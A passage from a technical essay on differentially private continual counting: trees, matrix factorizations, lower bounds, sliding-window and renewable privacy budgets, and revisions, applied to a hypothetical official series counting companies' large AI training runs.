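The tree and simple addition are both far more accurate than recomputing, but over five years the tree beats simple addition only in the daily series. A tree for 20 quarters needs blocks of five sizes, so each block gets ε = 0.4 instead of 2, and the extra noise per block outweighs the benefit of adding fewer numbers. The tree first becomes more accurate than simple addition at 901 reports, which would take 225 years in a quarterly series, and remains more accurate from 1,211 reports on.

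The tree is also less accurate than simple addition at showing growth from one quarter to the next, which may interest readers more than the total. In the eight-quarter example, the published total rises by 6 in the last quarter, although companies began 15 runs. The seventh and eighth totals have no block in common, so none of their noise cancels. In the 20-quarter series, the noise in the increase from the fifteenth to the sixteenth total has a standard deviation of 7.9, which can make the running total appear to fall. With simple addition, the noise in every quarterly increase has a standard deviation of 0.71.

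The tree is famous because many of its uses involve far longer series. Andersson and Pagh mention Google's next-word prediction for phone keyboards, where the running total is of model updates instead of runs.

### Matrix factorization

All three methods fit a more general scheme, which also yields better ones. Let x be the list of new runs per quarter, and let A be the square table with ones on and below the diagonal, so that Ax is the list of running totals. The office writes A as a product LR of two other tables. It computes Rx, adds a list z of independent noise values, and publishes

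L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz.

R determines which sums receive noise, and L determines how the office combines them into totals. If R is A itself, the office recomputes each total and adds noise to it. If R leaves x unchanged, the office adds up noisy counts. In the tree, each row of R corresponds to one block.

For Laplace noise, Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, give the largest variance in the series as

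2 × (longest row of L)² × (largest column sum of R)² / ε².

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a column sum adds the absolute values of the column's entries. For the 20-quarter tree, the longest row has length √4 and the largest column sum is 5, which gives a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of 7.1. With Gaussian noise, the length of R's longest column replaces the largest column sum. This change favors methods that spread a run over many small entries.

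The best-known factorization for Gaussian noise sets both L and R to the square root of A, the table that gives A when multiplied by itself. Each of its columns runs 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on down from the diagonal. For example, the noise in the fourth total is the fourth noise value plus 1/2 of the third, 3/8 of the second and 5/16 of the first. Each noise value has less weight in later totals but never drops out, so consecutive totals share much of their noise.

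Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay (2025), in *Normalized Square Root*, calculated the error of this method at the end of a series of n reports. Relative to the noise in a single release with the same guarantee, it is almost exactly 1.066 + ln(n)/π. A lower limit that they cite from Mathias, 1/2 + 1/(2n) + ln(n)/π, applies to the worst report under any factorization with Gaussian noise. Putting in 20 and 60 reports gives:

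| Method, with Gaussian noise | 20 reports | 60 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Adding up noisy counts | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Binary tree, worst report | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Square-root factorization | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Lower limit for any factorization | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With Gaussian noise, the tree is already as accurate as simple addition at 20 reports, and the square-root method has less than half the error of either. Henzinger and colleagues improved the square-root method by rescaling R so that all its columns have the same length. In a long series, this lowers the 1.066 to 0.846. No factorization can get below 0.701.

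These ratios make Gaussian noise look better than it is for a short series, because they are relative to a single release, which is noisier with Gaussian noise than with Laplace noise. For one count with ε = 2 and δ at one in a million, an exact calculation gives a standard deviation of 2.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.71 for Laplace noise. At the end of a 20-quarter series, the standard deviation is therefore about 4.5 with the square-root method and 3.2 with simple addition and Laplace noise. After 60 monthly reports, the two are nearly equal, at 5.3 and 5.5. Quarterly increases are again much less noisy with simple addition, at 0.71 against about 3.6.

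Combining the square-root table with Laplace noise does not help either. A run's entries in R add up to 5.0 over 20 quarters, so the final standard deviation is about 5.0.

### Trees in other number bases

The binary tree divides each block in two, but a tree can divide blocks into more parts. Wider trees have fewer levels, so each block gets a larger share of the budget, but a total may need several blocks from the same level. Andersson and colleagues reduce the number of blocks needed by allowing subtraction. In a tree that divides each block into seven, for example, the total after 18 quarters is three blocks of seven quarters minus quarters 19 to 21.

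Those last three quarters have not happened yet when the office publishes the eighteenth total. But the algorithm needs only their noise values, which it can draw at any time because they don't depend on the data. It adds the right combination of noise values to the exact total and publishes the result.

Base 19 works best for a long series, where its average squared error is about an eighth of the binary tree's. It is a poor choice for 20 reports. Base 7 does better there, but its worst standard deviation is 3.5, still slightly above the 3.2 of simple addition. For 60 monthly reports, a base 11 tree needs only two levels, and its worst standard deviation is 4.5, compared with 5.5 for simple addition. Measured by worst standard deviation, a two-level tree in a suitable base beats simple addition from about 30 reports on, long before the binary tree does.

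An office that publishes monthly gets a more accurate total from the base-11 tree, but the increase it reports from one month to the next can have a standard deviation of 4.7. If readers mainly want to know whether training is speeding up, simple addition is better even for a monthly series.

Arkhipov and Kalinin used a computer search to find a good factorization for a short series, then combined copies of it step by step into factorizations for longer ones. In a long series, their largest squared error is about 25 times smaller than the binary tree's, so the standard deviation is about five times smaller. These figures leave out terms that still matter at 20 or 60 reports. An office could run the same kind of search directly for its own number of reports, and might well find a better method than simple addition.

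### How much error is unavoidable

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2010 that the error of any differentially private running count over n time periods must grow at least in proportion to log n. The usual argument compares an empty series with many series that each contain a burst of k runs at a different time. If the published totals are always accurate to within k/2, they reveal when the burst happened. By group privacy, adding k runs can make any result at most e^(kε) times as likely as in the empty series, so the totals for the empty series must point to each possible burst time with probability at least e^(−kε). There are about n/k such times, and their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so k, and with it the error, must be at least roughly ln(n)/ε.

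For 20 reports at ε = 2, this argument rules out only algorithms that keep all 20 errors below half a run at least half the time.

The binary tree's error grows faster than log n, and for 16 years nobody knew whether a better algorithm could limit the growth to log n. In July 2026, Konstantina Bairaktari and Kasper Green Larsen showed that, for a fixed ε below 1 and a sufficiently small fixed δ above zero, any algorithm's error must grow at least as fast as (log n)^(3/2). The tree with Gaussian noise achieves this rate. They measured error as the expected value of the largest error anywhere in the series, for the least favorable data.

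An extended version, *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026), covers the case of δ = 0. There the largest error must grow at least as fast as (log n)²/ε, and the tree with Laplace noise achieves this rate. Both results hold even if the algorithm has all the data before it publishes anything, so the difficulty lies in publishing so many overlapping totals.

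*Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) extended the result to every δ up to 1/4 and to two further measures: the average squared error over the series and the largest expected squared error of any one report. The proof hides one change at a random place in random data. The change shifts every later total, so an attacker can look for it by comparing errors in different parts of the series, moving down a tree with four branches at each level. If the totals were accurate, the attacker would find the right place more often than privacy allows.

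Harrison and Leeman developed the proof with ChatGPT 6 Astra and several Gemini models, starting from Bairaktari and Larsen's argument. *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) fills in the missing steps of an early version of the proof and credits that version to ChatGPT.

Accepting a δ no larger than 1/n does not slow the growth of the error in a long series, because the minimum growth rate is the same as for δ = 0. The tree with Laplace noise achieves that rate.

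"Optimal" here refers only to how fast the error grows. The error of Arkhipov and Kalinin's method grows at the same rate as the tree's, but its squared error is one twenty-fifth as large. Harrison and Leeman's theorem also assumes that n times the larger of ε and δ is at least e^5500, a number with nearly 2,400 digits. Neither proof is a reason for an office to use the binary tree for 20 reports.

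The bounds also assume that events can be frequent. Bairaktari and colleagues cite an older algorithm whose error grows roughly as log n plus the square of the logarithm of the number of events. That algorithm would suit a daily series in which no company starts a large run on most days.

### Questions that are harder than counting

Some statistics lose far more accuracy than a running total does when an office publishes them repeatedly. Suppose the office tags each run with every chip type, cloud provider and country involved, and after each quarter publishes how many runs so far carry the most common tag. In a single release, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of tags. Jain and co-authors proved in 2023 that the error can be exponentially larger under continual observation, where the office publishes an updated count each quarter.

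Li, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error*, give the size of that error for T reports and d tags. With δ above zero and logarithmic factors ignored, it is the smallest of

√d/ε, T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) and T.

With many tags, repeated publication therefore increases the error by a factor of about T^(1/3) compared with a single release. With only a few tags, the office can keep a separate running total for each, and the error stays near √d/ε. The T^(1/3) increase also requires runs that carry many tags. If each run had exactly one tag, it would affect only one running total, and the office could use the full budget for each total.

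Li and colleagues avoided the T^(1/3) by allowing an error proportional to the true value. Their algorithm republishes its last answer until a private check finds that the answer has become too inaccurate, and only then spends budget on a new one. Dwork and colleagues used a similar rule in 2010. If the office accepts a relative error of 10%, it needs a new answer only when the true value has grown by about 10% since the last one, which happens rarely in a long series.

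That may still be too often for a young industry. A total that grows from 10 to 250 in five years passes through 34 such steps, more than the 20 quarterly reports, so the rule would save nothing. Accepting an error of 50% would reduce the number of steps to eight, but few readers would want a figure that inaccurate.

Li and colleagues prove that relative error no longer helps with picking out a category with a small total when the data depend on what the office publishes, as they would if companies timed their runs by the latest report. It still helps with their other three problems.

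### When one company contributes in every quarter

The standard deviations given so far for the running total are for noise that protects a single run at ε = 2. By group privacy, a company that begins 20 runs can have a total privacy loss of 40. To keep ε at 2 for the whole company, the office must scale the noise to everything the company might add to the total in five years. No amount of noise would be enough if the number of runs had no limit.

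If the office counts at most one new run per company per quarter, adding or removing a company can change 20 quarterly counts by 1 each. With Laplace noise, adding up the noisy quarterly counts gives a final total with a standard deviation of 63. The binary tree's standard deviation is at most 79, and recomputing each total gives 148. If the total reaches perhaps 250 runs, even a standard deviation of 63 is about 25% of it.

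Gaussian noise lowers the figure for simple addition to about 45, with δ at one in a million. It can't lower it further, because one company can change the final total by 20, and a single Gaussian release of that total would need just as much noise. Trees and factorizations work by keeping one run from counting in full in report after report, so they help much less when a company adds something new each time.

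Dwork and colleagues proved a general limit on accuracy. When the privacy guarantee covers everything a participant does, a statistic that can rise many times by a large amount has an unavoidable error that grows with the number of increases multiplied by their size. The office can respond by capping what one company contributes or by publishing a different statistic.

Capping each company at four runs over five years would lower the figure for simple addition with Laplace noise to 12.6. But the total would then leave out every further run by the most active companies, which are probably the ones readers care about most.

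A better choice might be the number of companies that have ever trained above the threshold. Each company enters that total once and never leaves it, so adding or removing a company changes the count of new companies in only one quarter, and by only 1. With a privacy budget of ε = 2 for each company over all five years, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 after 20 quarters.

The same idea can reduce the noise in the active-company count. If the office publishes a fresh count each quarter, with ε = 2 for each company over the whole series, the noise has a standard deviation of 14.1. The office could instead keep a running total of changes, adding 1 when a company becomes active and subtracting 1 when it stops. A company that trains without a break for five years then contributes a single change. If the office allows each company at most two changes, the standard deviation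 is 6.3 at the end of the series. With a limit of five changes, it is 15.8, which is worse than publishing fresh counts, so the method helps only if companies rarely stop and start again.

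## A fixed number of reports or a budget that renews

The active-company count is hard to protect because a company that keeps training can affect the count in every new report. The office therefore has to decide how long its privacy promise to a company lasts. It can set one budget for a stated number of reports and stop publishing when it runs out, or it can let the budget renew and promise to protect only part of each company's record.

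### A budget for a stated number of reports

Roth (2011), in *Streaming Algorithms*, works through the simplest division. If one entry can affect all T reports, each report gets ε/T, and its Laplace noise has scale T/ε. The noise grows in direct proportion to the horizon, the number of reports the budget has to cover. For the active-company count, these are the margins that contain 95% of noise values:

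| Total ε for one company | 20 reports | 40 reports | 60 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±30 | ±60 | ±90 |
| 10 | ±6 | ±12 | ±18 |

A budget of 2 is too small for five years of fresh quarterly counts, because the noise would be too large for a count that can only lie between 0 and 40. With a budget of 10, each count has a margin of error of ±6, as in the running example, or ±12 if the budget has to cover ten years.

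The office has to choose how many reports to budget for before it knows how long the series will last. Executive Order 14110, the mandate for the 2024 proposal, was in force for less than 15 months. An office that had planned 20 quarterly reports under it would have published at most five, each with four times as much noise as a plan for five reports would have needed.

A horizon can also turn out too short. Suppose the total budget is 10, each report uses 0.5, and the public still wants the series after report 20. If the office stops there, a company's privacy loss stays at or below 10 permanently. The office can still reprint old figures or publish a forecast based on them, because neither uses the filings again.

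The office can make the budget last longer by publishing less often or adding more noise, but only if it starts before the budget runs out. After 16 reports, the remaining budget is ε = 2. That is enough for four more reports at the usual accuracy, which would last one year if published quarterly or four years if published annually. Alternatively, it is enough for 20 more quarterly reports at ε = 0.1, each with a margin of ±30. Once the budget is used up, no finite amount of noise makes another count permissible.

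The remaining choice is to authorize a larger budget. The US Census Bureau raised its budget while still preparing the 2020 Census data, but this office would raise its budget after companies had filed under the earlier limit and it had published 20 reports. A second budget of 10 for the next five years would double the total limit to 20. If officials approve an increase every time the fixed budget runs out, it becomes a renewing budget in practice.

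### A series without an end date

An office can keep a lifetime budget without naming a last report if it spends less each time, so that the infinite sum converges. The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, or about 1.645. To spend 2 in total, the office gives report t

ε_t = 1.216 / t².

| Report | ε | Laplace scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.216 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 82 |
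| 20 | 0.003 | 329 |

Only the first three reports are more accurate than they would be if the office divided the same budget equally among 20 reports. By report 20, the office has spent 97% of the budget, and the noise is many times larger than the number of companies.

Reducing ε more slowly does not solve this. If ε never rises from one report to the next, the first t reports each get at least as much as report t, so report t can get at most 2/t. That allows 0.1 for report 20 and 0.02 for report 100, where the noise has a scale of at least 50. When the shares are very small, Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise. If the office divides a concentrated budget in proportion to 1/t², with δ at one in a million, the standard deviation at report 20 is about 70, compared with 465 for Laplace noise. Both are too large to be useful for a count that cannot exceed 40.

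The running total of runs is much easier to publish, as long as the privacy guarantee covers single runs. The publisher can add up noisy quarterly counts without setting an end date, and the privacy loss for any one run stays at 2 however long the series lasts. The standard deviation of the total grows only from 3.2 after 20 quarters to 7.1 after 100.

The methods that beat simple addition in long series do need an end date. The binary tree and the square-root factorization both use it to set their noise. In the square-root factorization, a run's privacy loss depends on a sum of squared weights that grows without limit as the series gets longer, so no fixed amount of noise would protect a run in an endless series.

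The usual remedy is the doubling trick, in which the office runs a fixed-length algorithm for one report, then a new one for two reports, then four, then eight. Chan, Shi and Song's hybrid version adds one noisy total for each completed run to the current algorithm's estimate, and divides the privacy budget between the totals and the algorithms. The error jumps when a new algorithm starts.

*Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) removes the need for restarts. Its method makes the weights in the table R shrink slightly faster, by a logarithmic factor, so that the sum of their squares is finite even for an endless series. The office can then fix the noise level at the start. But the weights in L shrink more slowly, and the variance of the total after t reports grows a little faster than (log t)². With well-chosen settings, the variance stays below twice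 that of the square-root method, which has to know the length in advance, for series of up to 2^32 reports.

In November 2026 Jacobsen and Fawaz corrected an error in numerical integration that had made the programs in their original experiments less private than intended. An office that adopts such a method would need someone to check the code as well as the proof.

Their algorithm also lets the office set a maximum length and an expected length separately, which lowers the error when the maximum is finite. The expected length can be a rough guess. For very long series, guesses wrong by a factor of 256 gave nearly the same largest error. For a quarterly series, though, simple addition is good enough. None of these methods solves the problem of a company that begins a new run every quarter.

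### Sliding-window privacy

In 2014, Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed a compromise called w-event privacy in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*. It protects whatever one participant does within any w consecutive reports, but not the participant's whole history. In the paper's example, a service publishes the number of cars on each road. The guarantee would hide any trip that fits within w consecutive reports, but not a commuter's habits over several years.

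Formally, two versions of the data are neighbors if they differ in at most one participant's record in each period, and if all the periods in which they differ fit inside a window of length w. The published series has to be almost as likely under one version as under the other, within the usual factor of e^ε. If the office draws fresh noise for each report, it is enough that

ε_(t−w+1) + … + ε_t ≤ ε for every report t.

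In the proof, reports outside the window are equally likely under both versions, so they cancel out of the ratio. Only the w reports inside the window contribute, and their losses add up to at most ε.

With w = 4 and a window budget of 2, the office can use ε = 0.5 for every quarterly count. The noise is the same as in the running example, with scale 2 and a margin of ±6. The office can continue indefinitely because each quarter, the ε it used a year earlier drops out of the window and becomes available again.

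A budget that resets every January gives weaker protection. The office could use 2 on the fourth-quarter report and another 2 on the next first-quarter report, for a total of 4 across two consecutive reports. Kellaris and colleagues point out that a window can overlap two calendar-year blocks, so an office that plans by block can give each one only half the window's budget.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to spend the same amount on every report, which Kellaris and colleagues call Uniform. Another simple method, Sample, spends the whole window's budget on one report and repeats its figure until the window has passed. For the office, this would mean publishing one fresh count a year, with a noise scale of 0.5, and reprinting it for the next three quarters even if the true count changed.

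### Budget distribution and budget absorption

Both simple methods ignore the data. Kellaris and colleagues wanted to spend more when the figures change and less when they don't, so they designed two adaptive methods, budget distribution and budget absorption. Each sets aside half the window's budget to test whether a new figure is needed and half to publish it. With w = 4 and ε = 2, the office proceeds like this:

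1. It takes the difference between the new true count and the last published figure, ignoring the sign, and adds Laplace noise. This test uses 0.25 every quarter, so its noise has scale 4.
2. It works out how much of the publication half, which is 1 in any four quarters, it may spend now. This gives the noise scale that a new figure would have.
3. If the noisy difference is larger than that scale, the office publishes a new noisy count. Otherwise it repeats the last figure and spends nothing from the publication half.

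The test needs noise even though the office never publishes its result, because readers can see whether the figure changed.

The two methods differ in the second step. Under budget distribution, the office spends half of the budget remaining in the current window. If it publishes several new figures in a row, each gets half as much budget as the one before until old spending drops out of the window.

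Under budget absorption, each quarter has a publication share of 0.25. If the office publishes no new figure in a quarter, that quarter's share carries over to the next new figure, which can use at most four shares, including its own. For each share a figure uses from an earlier quarter, the office must repeat the figure for one more quarter and lose that quarter's share. For example, if a figure used two earlier shares, the office must repeat it for the next two quarters.

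The table below assumes that the distribution test requires a new figure every quarter and that the absorption test requires none in the second and third quarters.

| Quarter | Distribution: ε for publishing | Noise scale | Absorption: ε for publishing | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 4.0 | none | repeats |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8.0 | none | repeats |
| 4 | 0.063 | 16.0 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
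| 5 | 0.281 | 3.6 | none | must repeat |
| 6 | 0.266 | 3.8 | none | must repeat |
| 7 | 0.195 | 5.1 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Without the forced repeats, quarters 4 to 7 could use 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 available for publishing in any four quarters. But with the repeats, if half the active companies stopped training in quarter 5, readers would not find out until quarter 7.

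Neither method suits a single count. Uniform has a noise scale of 2 every quarter. Budget distribution never has a lower scale here, and budget absorption does only when a new figure uses at least two shares from earlier quarters. The test for whether to publish a new figure is also unreliable. In a quarter when a new figure would have scale 4, the office would publish one 18% of the time even if the count exactly matched the last published figure. If the count differed from that figure by 6, the test would miss the change 30% of the time.

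These methods work better when the office publishes many figures at once. The test then uses the average change over all of them, which one participant can hardly affect, so it needs much less noise. Kellaris and colleagues tried their methods on traffic counts for 25,936 roads in Rome. Budget absorption's average error was as little as a tenth of Uniform's and a fifth of Sample's.

Later tests were less favorable. In *Benchmarking the Utility of w-event Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, Schäler, Hütter and Schäler (2023) ran 259,000 experiments with nine methods on artificial and real series. One of the two simple methods, Uniform or Sample, was usually the best or close to it. Adaptive methods tended to use too much of their budget on the first small changes of a rise and had little left for the fall that followed. Seven of the 16 earlier studies that Schäler and colleagues surveyed had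 not compared their new method with either simple one, which may be why nobody had noticed how well the simple methods performed.

Their results suggest choosing a method by how much the data fluctuates. Uniform has an average error of about w/ε, so it works well when the figures change by much more than that. For the quarterly count w/ε is 2, and a boom could easily move the count by 10 or more, so Uniform is the sensible choice. A monthly series with a 12-month window and the same budget would have an average error of 6, which could hide most real changes. In the benchmark, with ε = 1, even the best anomaly detectors did no better than chance once the window covered eight or more reports.

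### Different protection for different companies

If all participants share one window, it has to be long enough for the most cautious of them. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy*, let each participant choose a window and an ε. In their example, 100 drivers share their locations. Two want protection over eight time steps, and the rest need no more than four. Applying the eight-step window to everyone raises the average squared error from 32 to 128.

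Their solution uses random sampling. The office sets a common level ε* for the report and includes everyone whose own limit is at least that high. It includes a participant with a lower limit ε_i only with probability

(e^(ε_i) − 1) / (e^(ε*) − 1),

and then adds noise for ε*. Because cautious participants are often missing from the data, the report reveals less about them, and the formula makes their loss exactly ε_i.

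Suppose 38 of the 40 companies accept a budget of 2 per four quarters, while two insist on 2 for the full five years, or 0.1 per quarter. If the office applied that lower limit to everyone, the noise scale would be 10. If it instead samples the two cautious companies, giving each a 16% chance of being included each quarter, the scale is 2. When both are training, sampling makes the count too low by 1.7 on average, which is small compared with the four-fifths reduction in noise.

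Du and colleagues combined this sampling with budget distribution and budget absorption. On real data, their version of budget distribution had on average 68% less error than the original. On synthetic data, their version of budget absorption had 24.9% less error than the original. Part of the gain presumably comes from giving the less cautious participants weaker protection.

*Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also lets participants change their requirements over time. Each participant can set limits that cover past reports and limits that cover future ones, so with every new report the office has to account for the budget it has already used and leave enough for later reports. Error fell by at least 62.7% compared with budget distribution on real data and by at least 53.6% compared with absorption on synthetic data.

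Letting companies change their level of protection during the series would be risky in a small industry. If a company asked for stronger protection just before a large training run and the request became known, it would reveal the company's plans. An office that offered a choice would do better to have each company choose once, before the series starts. Even then, the companies that choose the strongest protection may be the ones readers most want to see in the count.

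### A new budget for new data

Another way to renew a budget is to attach it to the data. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system for training machine-learning models on data that keep arriving. Sage divides the data into blocks, such as one per day, and gives each block its own limit. Each analysis counts only against the blocks it uses. When a block reaches its limit, Sage retires it permanently, while new blocks arrive with their full budgets.

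Suppose the office treats each quarter's filings as a block with a limit of 2. Each quarterly count uses 0.5 from its own block, and an annual table uses another 0.5 from each of that year's four blocks. A later study of chip types uses 1 from the first block, which has then reached its limit. The other three blocks each have 1 left, and next year's blocks are untouched.

Lécuyer and colleagues call this accounting method block composition. They prove that the loss for one entry is no larger than the highest total spent on any single block, however many blocks there are. This holds because each entry belongs to one block, and changing it doesn't affect analyses that don't use that block. In tests on taxi rides and advertising data, with ε = 1 and δ at one in a million for the whole stream, Sage could train more than 15 new models a day and release each within a day. Two older accounting methods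 could handle no more than one model every two hours.

The guarantee covers a single entry, but a company makes a new entry every quarter. Even a single training run affects two quarterly blocks if it lasts from February to May. To protect everything a participant contributes, Lécuyer and colleagues would make one block per participant. New budget would then come only from new participants. The researchers consider this unlikely at mature companies, whose user numbers no longer grow fast, but possible at start-ups or hospitals. In the invented series, the list of 40 companies never changes, so all 40 blocks would exist from the first day and the office would never receive new budget.

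### Resets in deployed systems

Apple's early use of differential privacy became the best-known example of a budget that resets. Apple used the local form, in which each device adds noise before sending data. In 2017 Tang and co-authors examined the implementation and found that the guarantee applied to a single day. According to Jacobsen and Fawaz, one user's privacy loss could grow without limit over time. After a year of daily contributions, the bound on that loss would be 365 times the daily bound. *LDP-IDS* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2017 study as evidence that the loss over even a short period was too large for meaningful protection.

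*Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) describes such resets as a practical workaround for data that are still useful when the budget runs out. The operator restores the budget after a set time, regardless of how much the system has used. The paper calls this practice very problematic because, in the worst case, it multiplies the privacy loss by the number of resets.

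*Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) describes a Google system with a longer guarantee, which covers everything one user contributes over the length of the stream. The system publishes updated counts with algorithms for continual observation, and Google has used it for Google Shopping and Google Trends. Such a guarantee avoids budget resets during the stream, but users would still get a new budget if the operator ended one stream and started another. A published ε is therefore of little use unless the operator also states the period it covers and what happens afterward.

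### Testing the case for renewal

The case for renewing the budget rests on three assumptions: that old facts lose their sensitivity, that new data concern new people or companies, and that nobody combines reports from different periods. For companies that file every quarter, the first assumption is partly true and the other two are false.

Some facts about training become harmless with time. A company that released a model in 2028 probably doesn't mind if people learn in 2032 that it was training in 2027. But old behavior helps to predict current behavior. In the earlier example, each company had a 90% chance of doing the same in one quarter as in the quarter before. An outsider who learns what a company did a year ago can guess what it is doing now with 70% accuracy. The accuracy falls to 58% for facts that are two years old and 53% for facts that are three years old, which is barely better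 than a coin toss. On these numbers, a one-year window renews the budget too soon, and a three-year window is easier to defend. If companies change their behavior more slowly, the window should be longer still.

Andersson and colleagues turn the declining value of old data into a formal guarantee. The permitted loss for an entry of age d is ε × g(d), where g is a function that never decreases, so the protection of each entry weakens on a known schedule. One of their algorithms publishes a running total with

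g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2.

With ε = 0.2, the privacy loss for a single run is at most 0.4 in the first report that includes it. The limit rises to 1.2 by the fourth report, 2.1 by the twentieth and 2.5 by the fortieth. Protection is strongest while the run is recent and weakens much more slowly than with yearly resets.

This loses too much accuracy in a short series. The twentieth total would have a standard deviation of 15.8, compared with 3.2 for simple addition with a permanent limit of 2. The office could instead publish every count a year late, which makes the figures older but not noisier. Andersson and colleagues also build delay into their main algorithm. With a year's delay, the published figures reveal nothing about the past year's filings. The eventual privacy loss is the same, but by then the facts are older.

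The assumption that new data concern new units mostly holds if the office has promised to protect training runs, since each quarter brings new ones, but not if it has promised to protect companies, because the same 40 file every time. A budget of 2 per four quarters therefore lets a company's total privacy loss grow by up to 2 every year. The last column of the table shows how sure the chip supplier from the earlier example would typically become about whether the fortieth company always trained or never did, starting from a probability of 50%.

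| Time since the series opened | Reports | Limit on a company's total loss | Supplier's typical certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 years | 20 | 10 | 89% |
| 10 years | 40 | 20 | 99% |

The window guarantee holds in every row. It limits what the reports reveal about four quarters when the rest of the company's record stays the same, but the supplier is asking about the whole record.

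Block composition has a related weakness here. It accounts for what an analysis reads directly from a block, but a company's filings in later blocks may also reflect what it did earlier.

An official series makes reports easy to combine. The reports are public, use the same definitions and stay available for years, because people want to compare them. After ten years, an outsider could average 40 figures instead of 20. A business that gives figures to separate teams could forbid them to share. Lécuyer and colleagues allow each team a separate budget if the operator is willing to assume that the teams won't work together. A government office cannot make that assumption, because it publishes for everyone.

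### Whether a lifetime limit would end the series

Kellaris and colleagues defend a budget that renews. They argue that hiding a participant's entire history in an endless series requires infinite noise, and that nobody would design a traffic service to shut down on a date fixed in advance. On this view, a permanent limit protects companies only by making the statistics worthless or ending them.

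For the active-company count, the arithmetic supports them. If the total budget is 2 and no report gets more than the one before it, report 100 gets at most 0.02. A larger total only postpones the problem. With a total of 10, the series lasts five years at a margin of ±6, or a little over eight if readers accept ±10.

But the reply does not apply to every statistic. Under a lifetime limit of 2, the office could indefinitely publish the number of companies that have ever trained above the threshold, because each company enters that count only once. The count's standard deviation would still be only 4.5 after ten years. Readers would learn how widely the ability to train large models has spread, though not how many companies are using it now. The office could also publish the active-company count once a year at ε = 0.5, so the limit after ten years would be 5 instead of 20.

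The reply also assumes that the series has no end, but an office can plan for just ten years. Over those ten years, a renewing budget of 2 per four quarters and a fixed budget of 20 for 40 reports can use the same noise. From year eleven, the series continues under the renewing budget and the limit on each company's privacy loss rises by another 2 a year without anyone deciding that it should, while under the fixed budget officials have to stop or publicly approve a higher limit. That is a good reason to prefer the fixed budget, even if officials expect to extend it. An office that chooses renewal should publish the running limit, such as 10 after five years, next to the 2 it promises for each four-quarter window.

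## Revisions, corrections and reused noise

Official statistics are usually revised after publication, but both kinds of budget described so far rest on the assumption that the office publishes each quarterly count once and never changes it. Some companies file late, and others find out that they miscounted. Lawmakers can also redefine a large run, for instance by adding later fine-tuning to the original training, which leaves every earlier figure based on an outdated definition.

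Better methods also change old figures. The US Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators cover jobs, hiring and pay. The Bureau rebuilds the underlying files from all historical records every quarter, according to McKinney, Green and colleagues (2020) in *Total Error and Variability Measures for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators*. An improved way of filling gaps in the data therefore applies to the whole series.

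### What a revision costs

Some changes to a published figure use no privacy budget because they don't draw on the filings again. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026) call this property postprocessing invariance and list it among those that make private methods easier to design. The office can average four noisy counts into an annual figure or fix a typing error in a table. It can also use public information. If a company announces that it omitted a training run from its filing and so was left out of the first-quarter count, the office can add 1 to the published figure without reopening the filings.

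Recomputing the count from corrected filings and adding fresh noise is a new release, even if the correction changes nothing. If the office publishes a preliminary version of each quarterly count of active companies, then one that includes late filings, then a final one, the series has 60 releases over five years instead of 20. At ε = 0.5 each, the limit on one company's total privacy loss over that period rises from 10 to 30, the same as for a monthly series. For one company's data in one quarter, the limit rises from 0.5 to 1.5. An outsider who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company trained could become 82% sure that it did, instead of 62%.

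If the office wants to keep the total at 10, each version can have only ε = 1/6, and its 95% margin grows from ±6 to ±18. Averaging the three versions would still give a noisier result than a single count at ε = 0.5. Waiting for the late filings and publishing once is more accurate and uses no extra budget, but the figure is older when it comes out.

Changing the threshold uses more of the privacy budget because it affects the whole series. Recomputing all 20 quarters at the usual accuracy would use up to another 10 of every company's budget. The office could instead leave the old figures alone and publish one quarter under both definitions, which would use an extra 0.5. The difference between those two counts would have a standard deviation of 4, so the overlap would reveal only a large break in the series.

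The running total of runs is easier to correct if the office adds up noisy quarterly counts. To correct the first quarter, it draws new noise for that quarter's count only, then recalculates the later totals using the noisy counts it already has for the other quarters. Only runs begun in the first quarter lose privacy a second time. With the binary tree, each quarter belongs to several blocks, so the office would have to redo every published block that contains the error.

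Late filings need no revision if the office counts each run in the quarter when it learns of the run. Each run still enters one quarterly count, so its loss stays at 2, but some runs appear under the wrong date.

### A permanent distortion for every employer

An office could also avoid using privacy budget on fresh noise by drawing the noise once and reusing it. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are the best-known official statistics that do this. In *Dynamically consistent noise infusion and partially synthetic data as confidentiality protection measures*, Abowd, Gittings and colleagues (2012) say the indicators were first released in 2003, and believe this was the first large-scale use of noise in an official statistic. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives the starting date as 2002 and protests against a Commerce Department order that now bans the method.

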